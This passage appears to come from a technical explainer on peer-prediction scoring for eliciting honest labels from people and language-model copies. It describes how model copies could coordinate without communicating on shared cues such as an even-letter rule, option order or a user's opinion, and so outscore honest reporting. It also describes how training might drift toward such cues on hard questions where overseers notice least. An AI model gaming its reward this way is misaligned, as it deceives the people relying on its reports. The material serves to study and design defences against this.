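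For yes-or-no questions, Zhang and colleagues also designed a method that needs no lottery. The principal decides in advance how many yes answers there should be. If Ann gives too many, the principal changes randomly chosen yes answers to no, and if she gives too few, the principal changes randomly chosen no answers to yes. The principal then pays her for matching Ben. With 100 summaries and a target of 50, an honest reporter matches an honest peer about 67 times, while a reporter who always says yes matches 50 times.

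Honesty provably meets the stronger condition for any target, as long as Ben is honest and a peer is more likely to see an answer when the reporter sees it. But if the target were 80, two copies that share the rule of always saying yes would match 80 times, while honest copies would match only about 57 times. With a target of 50, two copies that ignore the texts can't average more than 50 matches unless something else links their answers.

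### What the principal still has to assume

The questions have to be similar and independent. If Ann's and Ben's penalty summaries come from the same document, and both reporters misread it the same way, their penalty answers will match more than half the time and honest reporters will lose money. A principal can reduce this risk by removing duplicates and taking each summary from a different document.

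Reporters also have to use the same rule for every question. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* notes that researchers usually justify this assumption by having the principal shuffle the questions, so that reporters can't tell them apart. Copies that each see a single question in a fresh run meet this condition more easily than people do, because no earlier answers can influence them. The copies can also share one scoring table, whereas reporters who differ in skill may need separate ones.

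Copies are most likely to break the condition that only their signals link their reports. Identical errors alone don't break it. They raise the average score of honest copies from 0.18 to 0.50, but honesty remains the highest-scoring rule. The incentive fails when copies can base their answers on something other than the signal. Shuffling hides a question's position but not its text, so copies could all say yes to the longer summaries. They would then match on every bonus question, and the penalty questions would cancel only the matches due to chance.

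## Why shared cues can pay better than the truth

Copies that all say yes to the longer summaries are coordinating on a feature that every reporter can see without effort. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a grader who checks only an essay's grammar, and *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) mentions reporters who answer according to the first letter of the question. Gao and colleagues proved in their 2016 paper on limited access to ground truth that payments based on reports alone can't rule out this kind of coordination.

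### Two impossibility theorems

The argument has three premises. First, reporters can see more than one signal about each question, such as a summary's length and its faithfulness. Second, the mechanism is detail-free, meaning the principal uses the same payment rule however the signals are distributed. Third, the payments depend only on the reports.

The first theorem is that every detail-free mechanism has some setting in which honesty is not the single best-paid equilibrium. To prove it, suppose that honesty is an equilibrium for two kinds of signal, A and B, and that honest reporters earn more with A. Now take a setting where the wanted signal is of kind B and reporters also see an unrelated cue of kind A. If they all report the cue, their reports look exactly like honest reports of a wanted signal of kind A, so they earn the same payments. Reporting the cue is therefore an equilibrium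 that pays more than honesty. If no kind of signal pays more than another, reporting the cue pays as much as honesty, so honesty is still not the single best-paid equilibrium.

The second theorem applies when the wanted signal takes effort to obtain and the cue takes none. There is then always a setting in which honesty leaves every reporter worse off than reporting the cue. The proof uses a cue with the same distribution as the wanted signal. Both kinds of report then earn the same on average, but only honest reporters have to make the effort.

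For example, suppose that half of all summaries are in a formal style, and that reporters who glance at a summary identify its style correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. If they say yes to the summaries that look formal, they will match 68% of the time on the same summary and 50% of the time across different summaries, just as honest readers do. Under the score of Dasgupta and Ghosh, they earn the same 0.18 as honest readers without reading the summaries.

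This second proof works even if the principal knows the exact distribution of honest reports, as in the method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, because reports about style have the same distribution.

Contrast-consistent search tries to find what a language model knows by looking for a feature of its internal activity that gives opposite answers to contradictory statements. In a related result, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can pass this test just as well as knowledge can.

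### An arbitrary rule that pays

The theorems show only that, for each mechanism, some cue defeats it. Copies of a model can easily construct a cue that defeats most of the usual mechanisms. Gao and colleagues suggest hashing a description of the object, which means putting the text through a fixed calculation whose result looks random.

Suppose copies say yes whenever the summary has an even number of letters. They then say yes about half the time, regardless of whether the summary is faithful. Two copies always match on the same summary and match half the time across different summaries, so their average score under correlated agreement is 1 − 0.5 = 0.50, compared with 0.18 for honest reporting.

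Shared errors raise the reward for honesty, but not enough to beat reporting a shared cue. Suppose two copies receive the same signal on half of the summaries and have independent errors on the rest. Honest copies then match with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.84 and earn 0.34.

| Measure | Honest, independent errors | Honest, same signal half the time | Even-letter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
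| Correlated agreement | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.10 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Determinant | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The mutual information row uses base-2 logarithms, so the 0.066 given earlier in natural logarithms becomes 0.10. Kong proves that the highest determinant yes-or-no reports can reach is 0.25. Because the determinant mechanism pays the square of the determinant, the even-letter rule earns nearly eight times as much as honest reporting with independent errors.

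A shared rule can earn more than honesty even if it splits the summaries unevenly or the copies don't always agree on it. Under correlated agreement, honesty with independent errors earns 0.18. A rule that every copy applies identically, giving yes on a fraction *q* of the summaries, earns 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is more than 0.18 for any *q* between 10% and 90%. A rule that splits the summaries evenly earns more than 0.18 as long as two copies match on it more than 68% of the time.

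Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of people who label images by the colour of the top-left pixel. They point out that correlated agreement is safe if reporting the wanted signal can earn more than reporting any other feature, which requires strong agreement between reporters and enough variety across questions. But yes-or-no reports can never earn more than 0.50, so honesty can at best tie with the even-letter rule, and if reading takes any effort, honesty becomes the worse choice.

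Asking for predictions doesn't remove the problem. In every detail-free mechanism Gao and colleagues knew of, including several that ask for predictions, reporters who all followed an evenly split, perfectly shared cue earned at least as much as honest ones. Under the robust truth serum, for instance, copies that follow the even-letter rule and predict one another perfectly get the highest possible score, as unanimous copies do.

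The original Bayesian truth serum is a partial exception. The theorems don't cover it because it needs a very large group. If everyone follows a perfectly shared cue, everyone can predict the answers, so the information score is zero, compared with 0.13 for honesty. But a slightly noisy cue can score higher than honesty. If each copy judges a summary's style correctly 90% of the time, answering by style has an average information score of 0.15.

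### How far copies meet the premises

Copies of a model see the same text and already share a rule, so they can all use any feature of the text without first having to agree on one, as people would. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*, concede that such agreement might be unlikely in a large class, but suggest that students who combine several superficial features could still reach similar grades.

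Preventing the copies from communicating doesn't solve this problem. Kong's proof for the determinant mechanism assumes that reporters who don't communicate choose their answers independently, but copies can still apply the same function to the same text.

The temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, so it partly determines how closely copies of a model share a rule for turning a prompt into an answer. At zero temperature, the software always picks the most likely word, so the prompt determines the answer and all copies follow exactly the same rule.

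That is true of honest answers as well. If copies at zero temperature judge half of the summaries faithful, honest copies also earn 0.50, and the even-letter rule is better only because it saves effort. But if they judge 90% faithful, honest copies earn 0.18 despite perfect agreement, and those using the even-letter rule still earn 0.50. At higher temperatures, honest copies disagree more often when the model is unsure, while copies that follow a rule with near certainty still match.

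The small variations that remain at zero temperature would barely affect a cue. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that more precise arithmetic removes nearly all of them. Even if these variations flipped each copy's answer on 2% of the summaries, two copies would still match 96% of the time and earn 0.46.

There is also direct evidence that copies of a model can coordinate without communicating. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a city or a letter of the alphabet. When the instructions rewarded matching, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for two people. When the instructions rewarded different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time, and people only 3.5%. Lower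 temperatures raised the models' agreement. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average.

Correlated agreement gives no reward to copies that always give the same answer, so to coordinate profitably they need a cue that varies from question to question. The order of the options can be such a cue. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models and found that they relied on surface cues, including option order. More reasoning didn't improve coordination. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first option in a randomly ordered list.

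Copies that habitually pick the first option could earn a high payment by accident. Suppose the principal shuffles "yes" and "no" for each question but shows every copy the same order. The copies then say "yes" half the time and always match each other, which earns them 0.50. If the principal shuffles the options separately for each copy, the habit earns nothing.

### Whether training would lead to a cue

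Even if a cue pays more than honesty, a model in training may not find it. Suppose that on each summary a copy follows the even-letter rule with probability *e* and otherwise answers honestly. Under correlated agreement, the average score is

0.18(1 − *e*)² + 0.5*e*².

This value falls until *e* reaches about 26% and returns to its starting value only at about 53%. Both figures match those for copies that sometimes blindly said yes under output agreement. Subtracting matches across different questions removed that tipping point for constant answers, but it returns when the copies share a cue. A mostly honest model therefore has some protection here too.

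The protection is missing on questions the copies can't judge at all. If their honest answers are unrelated to one another, honesty scores zero, and the score is 0.5*e*², which rises as soon as *e* does. A model could therefore start using a cue on the hardest questions, where its principal is least able to notice.

Experiments with simpler rewards show that training can lead a model to an uninformative rule, but doesn't always. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on science problems and rewarded it for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The model ended up giving 0 as its final answer to every problem. In two examples, its written reasoning reached the right answer, but it still gave 0 and received the full reward.

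The result of training can depend on the model's starting point. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes tests in which another small model answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. When rewarded for agreement, it mostly settled on one letter for all the questions. An exploration bonus, which encourages a model to keep trying different answers, could prevent this collapse. With a majority-vote reward, every run that started with a broad spread of answers collapsed when the bonus was 20% below a predicted threshold, and none did when it was 18–25% above. In some set-ups, a bonus too small to reverse a collapse was still large enough to prevent one.

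*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority-vote rewards can replace rewards for verified answers. It focuses on whether the reward's errors have something in common across a batch of questions. A cue that copies of a model use throughout the batch could produce such errors.

None of these experiments directly tests the argument of Gao and colleagues. Rewards for agreement also reward giving the same answer to every question, so the models could earn them without a cue that varies across questions.

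Which cue a model found would probably depend on what stands out to it. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for getting true-or-false judgments from models. Most of the methods used no correct answers for the task. They had to identify correct solutions to maths problems after the researchers added an irrelevant feature to some solutions. When the feature was a character in the prompt agreeing with a solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by no more than 5 points, and a change of tense by no more than 2. Nearly all the methods sorted political statements by political leaning when the task was to judge their accuracy.

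These methods don't use peer scores, but the results suggest that an even number of letters is a less likely cue than a summary's tone or a user's opinion. A user's opinion could work very well as a shared cue. If users say yes to half of the questions and all copies see the user's answer, copies that repeat it score 0.50 under correlated agreement.

### What the principal can do

The theorems no longer apply if the payments depend on something besides the reports. A principal who suspects that copies are basing their answers on the length of the summaries can choose bonus and penalty summaries of the same length. Copies that do this then match on the penalty questions as well as the bonus question, so they earn nothing. Honest copies still earn 0.18 if faithfulness is unrelated to length. More general methods subtract whatever a known cue predicts about the reports.

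All of these methods require the principal to identify the cue, and a text has many features that could be the cue. Gao and colleagues propose checking some reports against trusted answers, which doesn't require identifying the cue.

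## Discounting what the shared model already says

If reporters may be relying on a language model's answers, the principal can ask the model the same questions. The principal can then group the questions by the model's answer and pay only for agreement beyond what that answer predicts.

### Paying separately for each level of effort

The idea predates chatbots and appears in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018), which aims to get graders to assess an essay's argument and not only its grammar. Kong and Schoenebeck sort what a grader can learn into levels that take increasing effort, and assume that anyone who reaches a higher level also knows what is learned at the lower ones. For example, people who know that Maine is the US state closest to Africa also know that most people will say Florida.

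In the paper's main example, a grader can check an essay's length, writing and quality. Length is unrelated to the other two, but writing and quality are both good or both bad in 80% of essays. Graders judge length correctly every time, writing 90% of the time and quality 70% of the time. The table gives the mutual information, calculated with natural logarithms, between one grader's signals and those of a peer who checked all three. Two columns use conditional mutual information, which measures how much information one signal gives about another beyond what a third already gives.

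| What the grader checked | Peer's length signal | Peer's writing signal, given length | Peer's quality signal, given both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.6931 | 0 | 0 | 0.6931 |
| Length and writing | 0.6931 | 0.2218 | 0.0041 | 0.9190 |
| Length, writing and quality | 0.6931 | 0.2259 | 0.0115 | 0.9305 |

A grader who never judges the quality still gets 99% of the highest total. Kong and Schoenebeck therefore pay for each kind of information at its own rate. Suppose that judging quality takes two of the graders 5 units of effort each and the other eight 10 units each. To make judging quality worthwhile for those two, the principal pays a rate of about 424 for information about quality, 0.56 for writing and almost nothing for length. The other eight then do best by not grading at all. The rate of 424 also magnifies any error in estimating the amount of information about quality,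 which is only 0.0115.

To base payments on actual reports, the principal asks graders to report their cheap signals along with their grades. The principal then scores the grades much as Dasgupta and Ghosh do, but matches the bonus and penalty essays on their cheap signals, just as a principal can match summaries by length. A grader who praises every essay without typos then earns nothing for quality.

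This works only if at least two graders judge the quality of each essay, because otherwise there is no peer report to compare with. Careful graders also have to know which low-effort signals the others use. Kong and Schoenebeck concede that careful graders may not know this, for example if careless graders agree to report the third letter of the third word. But the principal could collect low-effort signals without the careful graders, by giving some people 15 seconds per essay or by using machine learning.

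### Crowd workers who copy a model

Language models have made the machine-learning option practical, but they have also made the problem worse. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed answers written with a language model. The most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast work. A principal who collects yes-or-no labels has fewer clues, because a label has no style.

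Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) designed a score for this situation in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. It is a version of correlated agreement, which rewards matches on the same question and subtracts matches across different questions. It works as follows for two workers, Ann and Ben.

1. The principal puts some or all of the questions to a language model and records its answers.
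2. For each model answer *k*, the principal takes the questions that got this answer and calculates a delta matrix from the workers' reports on them:
 Δ(*i*, *j*, *k*) = P(Ann says *i* and Ben says *j*, given *k*) − P(Ann says *i*, given *k*) × P(Ben says *j*, given *k*).
 Together, these matrices form the delta tensor.
3. The principal makes a scoring table with a 1 for each positive entry and a 0 for every other entry.
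4. For a bonus question that both Ann and Ben answered, Ann earns the table's entry for their two reports.
5. The principal picks a penalty question that Ben answered and that got the same model answer, looks up the entry for Ann's bonus report and Ben's penalty report, and subtracts it.
6. The principal averages Ann's scores separately for each model answer, then weights these averages by how common each model answer is.

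If the questions are yes-or-no and the signals are positively correlated, the principal can skip steps 2 and 3 and count exact matches.

In the summary example, suppose a model is right as often as the workers (80% of the time), errs independently of them, and always gives the same answer to the same question. An honest worker says yes to 68% of the summaries the model calls faithful, and two honest workers both say yes to 52% of them. The delta entry is 0.52 − 0.68² = 0.058, and the average score is twice that, or 0.12.

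| Pair of workers | Correlated agreement | Conditioned on the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One honest, one copying the model | 0.18 | 0 |
| Both copying the model | 0.50 | 0 |

Workers who copy the model score far higher than honest ones if their peers copy it too, unless the scoring conditions on the model's answer. Conditioning reduces the copiers' score to zero, because their answers never vary among questions with the same model answer. It also lowers honest workers' scores by about a third, because the model's answer already contains part of what they know.

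### What one sample leaves behind

Zhang and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy, up to an error term, under two strong assumptions. The first is that a worker's copied answer adds almost no information about the truth beyond the principal's sample of the model's answers. The second is that two workers' copied answers are almost independent, given the truth and the principal's sample.

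The assumptions leave little room for error. For yes-or-no questions, if the remaining dependence is 0.01 wherever the assumptions want zero, the error term in the theorem is 0.28. The theorem says something only if honest workers' answers have a larger dependence than this, measured by adding up the absolute values of the delta entries. In the summary example, that sum is only 0.23. (The average score is half the sum. Zhang and colleagues treat the two as equal, which doesn't affect comparisons between workers.)

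Both assumptions hold if a model always gives the same answer to the same question, as in the table above. They usually fail if its answers vary. Suppose a model says yes 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the other half. Two workers who each take a fresh answer from the model both say yes to 41% of the questions. If their answers were independent, the figure would be 25%. All four delta entries are therefore 0.16 in size, and the dependence is 0.64.

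Now suppose the principal also takes one answer from the model, and it is yes. The model probably leans towards yes on this question, but there is a 10% chance that it leans towards no. Among questions with this answer, the two workers both say yes 73% of the time, compared with 0.82² or 67% if they were independent. The dependence has fallen to 0.23. Some remains because the model's leaning still varies among these questions and affects both workers' answers.

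The principal can reduce it further by taking several answers to each question and grouping the questions by how many of those answers were yes. The table shows the effect if the model leans towards the truth on 87.5% of the questions, which makes a single answer right 80% of the time. The last three columns are average scores.

| Answers the principal takes | Dependence of two copied answers | Both copy | One copies, one is honest | Both honest |
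|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

With one answer, two workers who copy still score as high as two honest ones. With more answers, the copiers' score approaches zero, while the honest workers' score levels off at 0.08, which reflects what they know beyond the model's leaning. However, using more answers leaves fewer questions in each group, so the scores become noisier.

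### Mixing the model's answer with one's own

Zhang and colleagues also argue that their strong assumptions are necessary. If two copied answers remain linked given the truth and the principal's sample, workers can in some settings earn more by combining the copied answer with their own judgment than by reporting honestly. The example in their proof is flawed because it links a worker's own judgment to the copied answer even given the truth, which their model rules out. But the conclusion holds in other examples.

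Suppose the workers use a model that the principal hasn't sampled. Because of a formatting quirk, the model outputs "no" for the same 5% of summaries every time, whether or not they are faithful, and "yes" for the rest. Workers who copy it score about 0.10, less than the 0.12 for honest workers. But workers who read each summary, and report "no" if either their own judgment or the model's output is "no", score 0.14.

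This takes more work than honesty, so Zhang and colleagues consider it unrealistic for people who cheat to save effort. They focus on what they call naive strategies, in which a worker answers some questions honestly and the rest without using their own judgment, by copying a model or guessing. A weaker assumption is enough against these strategies. Given the principal's sample, two honest answers must depend on each other more strongly than two copied answers do, and more strongly than an honest answer and a copied one do.

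The distinction matters more when the reporters are models. There is no particular reason to expect a model in training to avoid mixed strategies, since combining a judgment with a cue may take no more effort than reporting the judgment alone.

### Tests on toxicity and preference labels

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumptions on two sets of labels from human workers. In one, five workers each judged whether comments on political news were hateful, offensive or toxic (3,459 comments). In the other, workers rated their preference between two chatbot answers to the same prompt on a five-point scale (10,461 pairs). The researchers then had five language models label the same items three times each, using two answers to represent workers who copied and the third as the principal's sample. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small models from Google, Microsoft and Mistral, all much weaker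 than current ones.

The strong assumptions failed even when the workers and the principal used the same model. On the preference labels, two GPT-4 answers had a dependence of 0.26 after conditioning on a third, compared with about 0.05 for random answers. The example above shows the same pattern, because one sample is not enough to identify the model's leaning.

The weaker assumption mostly held when the principal sampled the model that the worker copied. Before conditioning, GPT-4's preference labels were more closely related to a human's than two experts' labels were to each other. After conditioning on another GPT-4 answer, the two experts' labels were more closely related. Across all combinations of the five models and four kinds of label, pairs of human answers had stronger dependence than pairs of copied ones in 99 of 100 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. For GPT-3.5 on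 toxicity, the dependence was 0.167 for the human pairs and 0.161 for the copied pairs.

The exception was GPT-4 on preference labels, where the dependence was 0.26 between two copied answers and 0.23 between two human answers. When the principal sampled a different model from the one the worker copied, copied answers often remained clearly related to human answers.

To test detection, the researchers replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% of workers copied a model, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% mostly gave the most common label. They measured how well each score separated the cheaters from the original workers using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen original worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives the average AUC when the cheaters copied GPT-4, with the 10th percentile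 across trials in brackets.

| Labels | Correlated agreement | Conditioned version |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preference | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

Conditioning changed the average only slightly on the comment labels but substantially on the preference labels. Without it, the worst trials on the preference labels fell below 0.5, meaning that cheaters tended to outscore the original workers.

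The largest gain came in the one setting where the weaker assumption failed. This is probably because only a minority of workers copied GPT-4, so a copier was usually paired with a worker who hadn't, and their answers depended little on each other after conditioning. If nearly everyone copied GPT-4, the few honest workers would probably score lowest.

Across five models and four kinds of label, conditioning raised the average AUC in 19 of 20 cases and the worst-tenth level in all 20. But expectation-maximisation, an older technique that estimates the true answers and each worker's reliability together, did better on preference labels when the cheaters copied GPT-3.5 (0.96 against 0.91) or Microsoft's model (0.97 against 0.93). Zhang and colleagues point out that such techniques work well when there are few cheaters or when each uses a different model, because the cheaters' answers then stand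 out from the majority.

The principal doesn't need the model's answer to every question. Having answers to half of the questions was enough to beat unconditioned scoring in nearly every setting, and a fifth was sometimes enough. A principal who doesn't know which model the workers use can compute a separate score for each candidate model and keep the lowest. This gave the steadiest results when cheaters chose at random between two models and the principal sampled both. It doesn't protect against a model that isn't among the candidates.

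These tests treated all the original workers as honest, although some may have been cheating. The tests also relied on simulated cheaters, none of which adapted to the score.

### When the model is better than the workers

Conditioning makes sense when people know something the model doesn't. If the model is always right, the only agreement left to reward is on shared mistakes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the method for subjective questions and for tasks where human experts set the standard.

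Well before that point, the reward for honest work becomes very small. In the summary example, honest workers average a score of 0.12 if the model is right 80% of the time, 0.06 at 90% and 0.007 at 99%. If reading a summary costs a worker a dollar, the principal has to multiply the scores by about 9, 15 or 140 to make reading worthwhile. A single score can be as low as −1, so a principal who pays for each summary separately and can't fine workers would also have to add $9, $15 or $140 to every payment.

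Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a related result for workers who see a model's answer and can correct it. If payments depend only on whether answers are correct, the cost of keeping workers attentive grows without limit as the model's error rate falls towards zero. If payments rise linearly with accuracy, the cost grows at least in proportion to one over the error rate. The theorem also covers checks of agreement with other workers, but not payments that use the model's own answers, though the figures above grow in the same way.

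Zhang and colleagues assume that a worker's judgment and the model's answer are related only because both depend on the truth. This assumption can fail if honest workers see a model's answer before forming their own view. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 people labelled subjective items, some of them with a model's suggestions on screen. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. Conditioning on the model's answer would remove the part of their agreement that came from the suggestions. It would also give little credit to someone who considered a suggestion carefully and accepted it, because that person's report looks the same as a copied one.

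### When every reporter is a copy

In a crowd of people, a worker can submit the model's answer instead of an honest judgment. When every reporter is a copy of the model, that answer is each reporter's honest judgment, and the principal's sample from the model is one more report of the same kind.

The column for two workers who copy therefore also applies to two honest copies of the model. If the model says yes 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% on the other half, honest copies earn an average of 0.32 without conditioning, 0.12 when the principal conditions on one answer and 0.01 when the principal conditions on five. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, they earn nothing with conditioning. As before, copies that swap yes and no earn as much as honest ones, whether or not the principal's sample is swapped too. The principal can therefore use conditioning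 to detect information that a reporter adds to the model's, but not to check whether the model is honest.

Conditioning on the principal's sample can still be useful if some copies have more information than the principal's copy. Suppose the principal's copy sees only the summary and is right 60% of the time, while two other copies also see the original document and are right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Conditioning lowers their score only from 0.18 to 0.17, so nearly all of it rewards what they learned from the document. The principal's copy has the same role as the grader who has 15 seconds per essay.

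The principal might also sample an earlier version of the model to reward what later training has added. But training can add a shared cue as well as knowledge. If the newer copies follow the even-letter rule, their answers are unrelated to the earlier version's, so conditioning on the earlier version's answers leaves their score at 0.50. Sampling the newer version instead would reduce that score to zero, but it would also give a score of zero to honest copies that always agree with one another.

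## Reporters who differ in skill, bias or model

If a principal replaces some of the copies with other models, the reports no longer all come from one source. But correlated agreement uses the same scoring table for every pair of reporters, which can fail when the reporters differ, because two informative reporters may still disagree systematically.

Suppose that essays are weak, fair or strong in equal numbers. Model A always gives the right grade. Model B is harsher, calling strong essays fair and all others weak. B's grades show which essays are strong, but if the principal pays for exact matches, B earns nothing by reporting them, because it matches A on a third of the essays, the same rate as across different essays. B would average 0.33 by saying "strong" whenever it thinks an essay is fair, so the payments give B an incentive to adopt A's scale.

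A table made for this pair solves the problem. It counts B's "weak" as agreeing with A's "weak" or "fair", and B's "fair" as agreeing with A's "strong". B then averages 0.44 for honest grades.

### Grouping similar reporters

*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) extends correlated agreement to reporters who differ from one another. In one of its examples, four reporters answer yes-or-no questions. Ann and Ben tend to agree with each other, as do Cal and Dee, but each pair tends to disagree with the other. If the principal pays for exact matches and picks peers at random, each honest reporter averages −0.03, so always saying yes pays better. With a separate table for every pair of reporters, honest reporters average 0.23.

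Learning a separate table for each pair of reporters takes a lot of data, since 100 reporters form 4,950 pairs. Agarwal and colleagues therefore put similar reporters into groups and learn one table for each pair of groups, including each group paired with itself, so ten groups need only 55 tables.

The algorithm decides whether Ann belongs in Ben's group by comparing both with a third reporter, Cal. If Ann's delta matrix with Cal is close to Ben's, Ann joins the group. A reporter who fits no existing group starts a new one.

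The principal can then learn the tables in two ways. It can pick a member of each group and count how often each pair of answers occurs on the same question. Or it can estimate each group's average confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each answer for each true answer, and calculate the tables from these matrices. The second method works even if no two reporters answer many of the same questions, but it assumes that errors are independent given the truth. Models with shared errors violate that assumption, so counting is safer for them.

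The guarantee is informed truthfulness with a margin of error of ε₁ + ε₂. No set of answering rules can raise a reporter's average score more than this above the average for honest reporting. The grouping error, ε₁, is the largest difference between a pair of reporters' delta matrix and the matrix for their groups, summing absolute differences over all entries. The learning error, ε₂, is the difference between the estimated and true group matrices, measured the same way. Reports that ignore the signal score zero on average, so they score strictly less than honest reports if honest reports would average more than ε₁ + ε₂ with perfect tables.

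As in the proof for correlated agreement, nothing pays more than honest reports scored with the right table. A wrong table lowers the payment for honest reports only where an estimated entry has the wrong sign. The loss there is at most the absolute value of the true entry, which is smaller than the estimate's error because the two entries have opposite signs.

The bound can overstate the harm from grouping. In the example with four reporters, grouping Ann with Ben and Cal with Dee gives an ε₁ of 0.2, but the grouping does no harm because every sign is right.

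The data needed for grouping grow roughly in proportion to the number of reporters, while the data needed for the tables depend mostly on the number of groups. With direct counting, doubling the number of possible answers requires about four times as much data if everyone answers the same questions. Under the bound for confusion matrices, doubling that number requires about 128 times as much.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the grouping on eight sets of labels from crowd workers, including labels for the sentiment of tweets and the breeds of dogs. Each set had 10 to 766 workers and two to four possible labels. When the number of groups was 15% of the number of workers, the most an average worker could gain by misreporting was less than 20% of the expected honest payment. The calculations used existing labels and left out the learning error. They also used the true answers to estimate each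 worker's confusion matrix, and a principal who needs peer prediction usually doesn't have those answers.

Even a perfect table rewards answers for being informative, not for being accurate, so a reporter who is always wrong on yes-or-no questions can earn as much as one who is always right. The principal still has to decide whose answers to accept as stated.

### Unlike questions

Questions can differ as well as reporters. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*, by Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016), considers a map platform that asks users whether a restaurant is noisy or serves wine. If the usual answers to the penalty questions differ from those to the bonus question, the penalty no longer cancels out chance matches. In an example with three kinds of question, honest reporters score −0.08 on average, while a reporter who always says no scores 0.15 on average when paired with an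 honest peer.

Mandal and colleagues correct this by building a table for each bonus question. A pair of answers counts as agreement if it is more common on that question than across the other questions that could serve as penalties. This restores informed truthfulness if each corrected matrix is symmetric and has no zero entries. The method had better incentive properties than earlier scores in simulations based on user reports from a map platform, covering about 20,900 combinations of region, business type and question.

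But the proof assumes that reporters use the same rule for every kind of question. Suppose that half the questions are about noise and half about wine, and that all copies say yes to noise questions and no to wine questions. They always match on the bonus question. If the principal learns the tables from these reports, two answers count as agreement only if both are the usual answer to the bonus question, which happens on the penalty questions a quarter of the time. The copies therefore earn 0.75 on average without knowing anything about the restaurants. Taking the penalty questions from the same kind as the bonus question reduces this to zero.

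### Three unlike reporters and one question

Learning tables requires many questions. According to Agarwal and colleagues, earlier work proved that a principal who asks only for answers to one question, and doesn't know how reporters' signals are distributed, can't give unlike reporters a strict incentive to be honest. Schoenebeck and Yu (2023) avoid this limit in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* by asking one reporter for predictions. The three reporters have different roles:

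1. The target and the source each answer the question.
2. The expert predicts the target's answer.
3. The expert learns the source's answer and predicts the target's answer again.

The expert earns the log scores of both predictions. In one version, the target earns the log score of the second prediction minus that of the first. The source's payment depends only on the first prediction, which the source can't affect. The principal randomly assigns the roles of source and target after both reporters have answered, so each has a reason to be honest.

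In the summary example, suppose Ann is the expert, Ben the target and Cal the source. Ann saw yes, so she predicts that Ben will say yes with probability 0.68. If Cal says yes, she raises this to 0.765, and if Cal says no, she lowers it to 0.5. These are Ben's payments:

| Ben's report | Cal says yes | Cal says no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| No | −0.31 | +0.45 |

Averaged over everyone's signals, Ben earns +0.03 by being honest and −0.12 by swapping his answers. His honest average is the mutual information between his and Cal's signals given Ann's, and the three reporters together earn twice this amount. Distorting an answer can't raise mutual information, so the group earns more from honesty than from any other equilibrium, except those that only relabel the answers.

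The reporters must share a prior and know how they differ, but the principal doesn't need to know, because the expert's predictions take the differences into account. This version also requires the logarithmic rule. Schoenebeck and Yu give an example with a quadratic rule in which the target raises its payment from 0.088 to 0.099 by misreporting one of its signals. In a second version, which pays the source for improving the expert's prediction, honesty remains an equilibrium under any strictly proper rule.

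The source's report must also give the expert new information. If two of the three reporters are copies with identical signals, the target can earn a payment only when the third, different model is the expert. An expert that is a copy of the source gets no new information from it, and one that is a copy of the target already has the target's answer. When the different model is the expert, an honest target earns 0.63 on average, about 18 times as much as with three independent reporters, even though the copies' answers are no more accurate.

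An expert that can read the question may also foresee a shared cue. If it knows that the copies follow the even-letter rule, it can predict the target's answer before hearing from the source, so the target earns nothing. A noisy cue can still earn the target more than honesty does. If each reporter judges a summary's style correctly 90% of the time, the target earns 0.06 by answering according to style and 0.03 by answering honestly.

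Schoenebeck and Yu suggest that a learning algorithm could replace the expert, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen have built a method for evaluating and training language models on these roles.

### Peers from the same model or another

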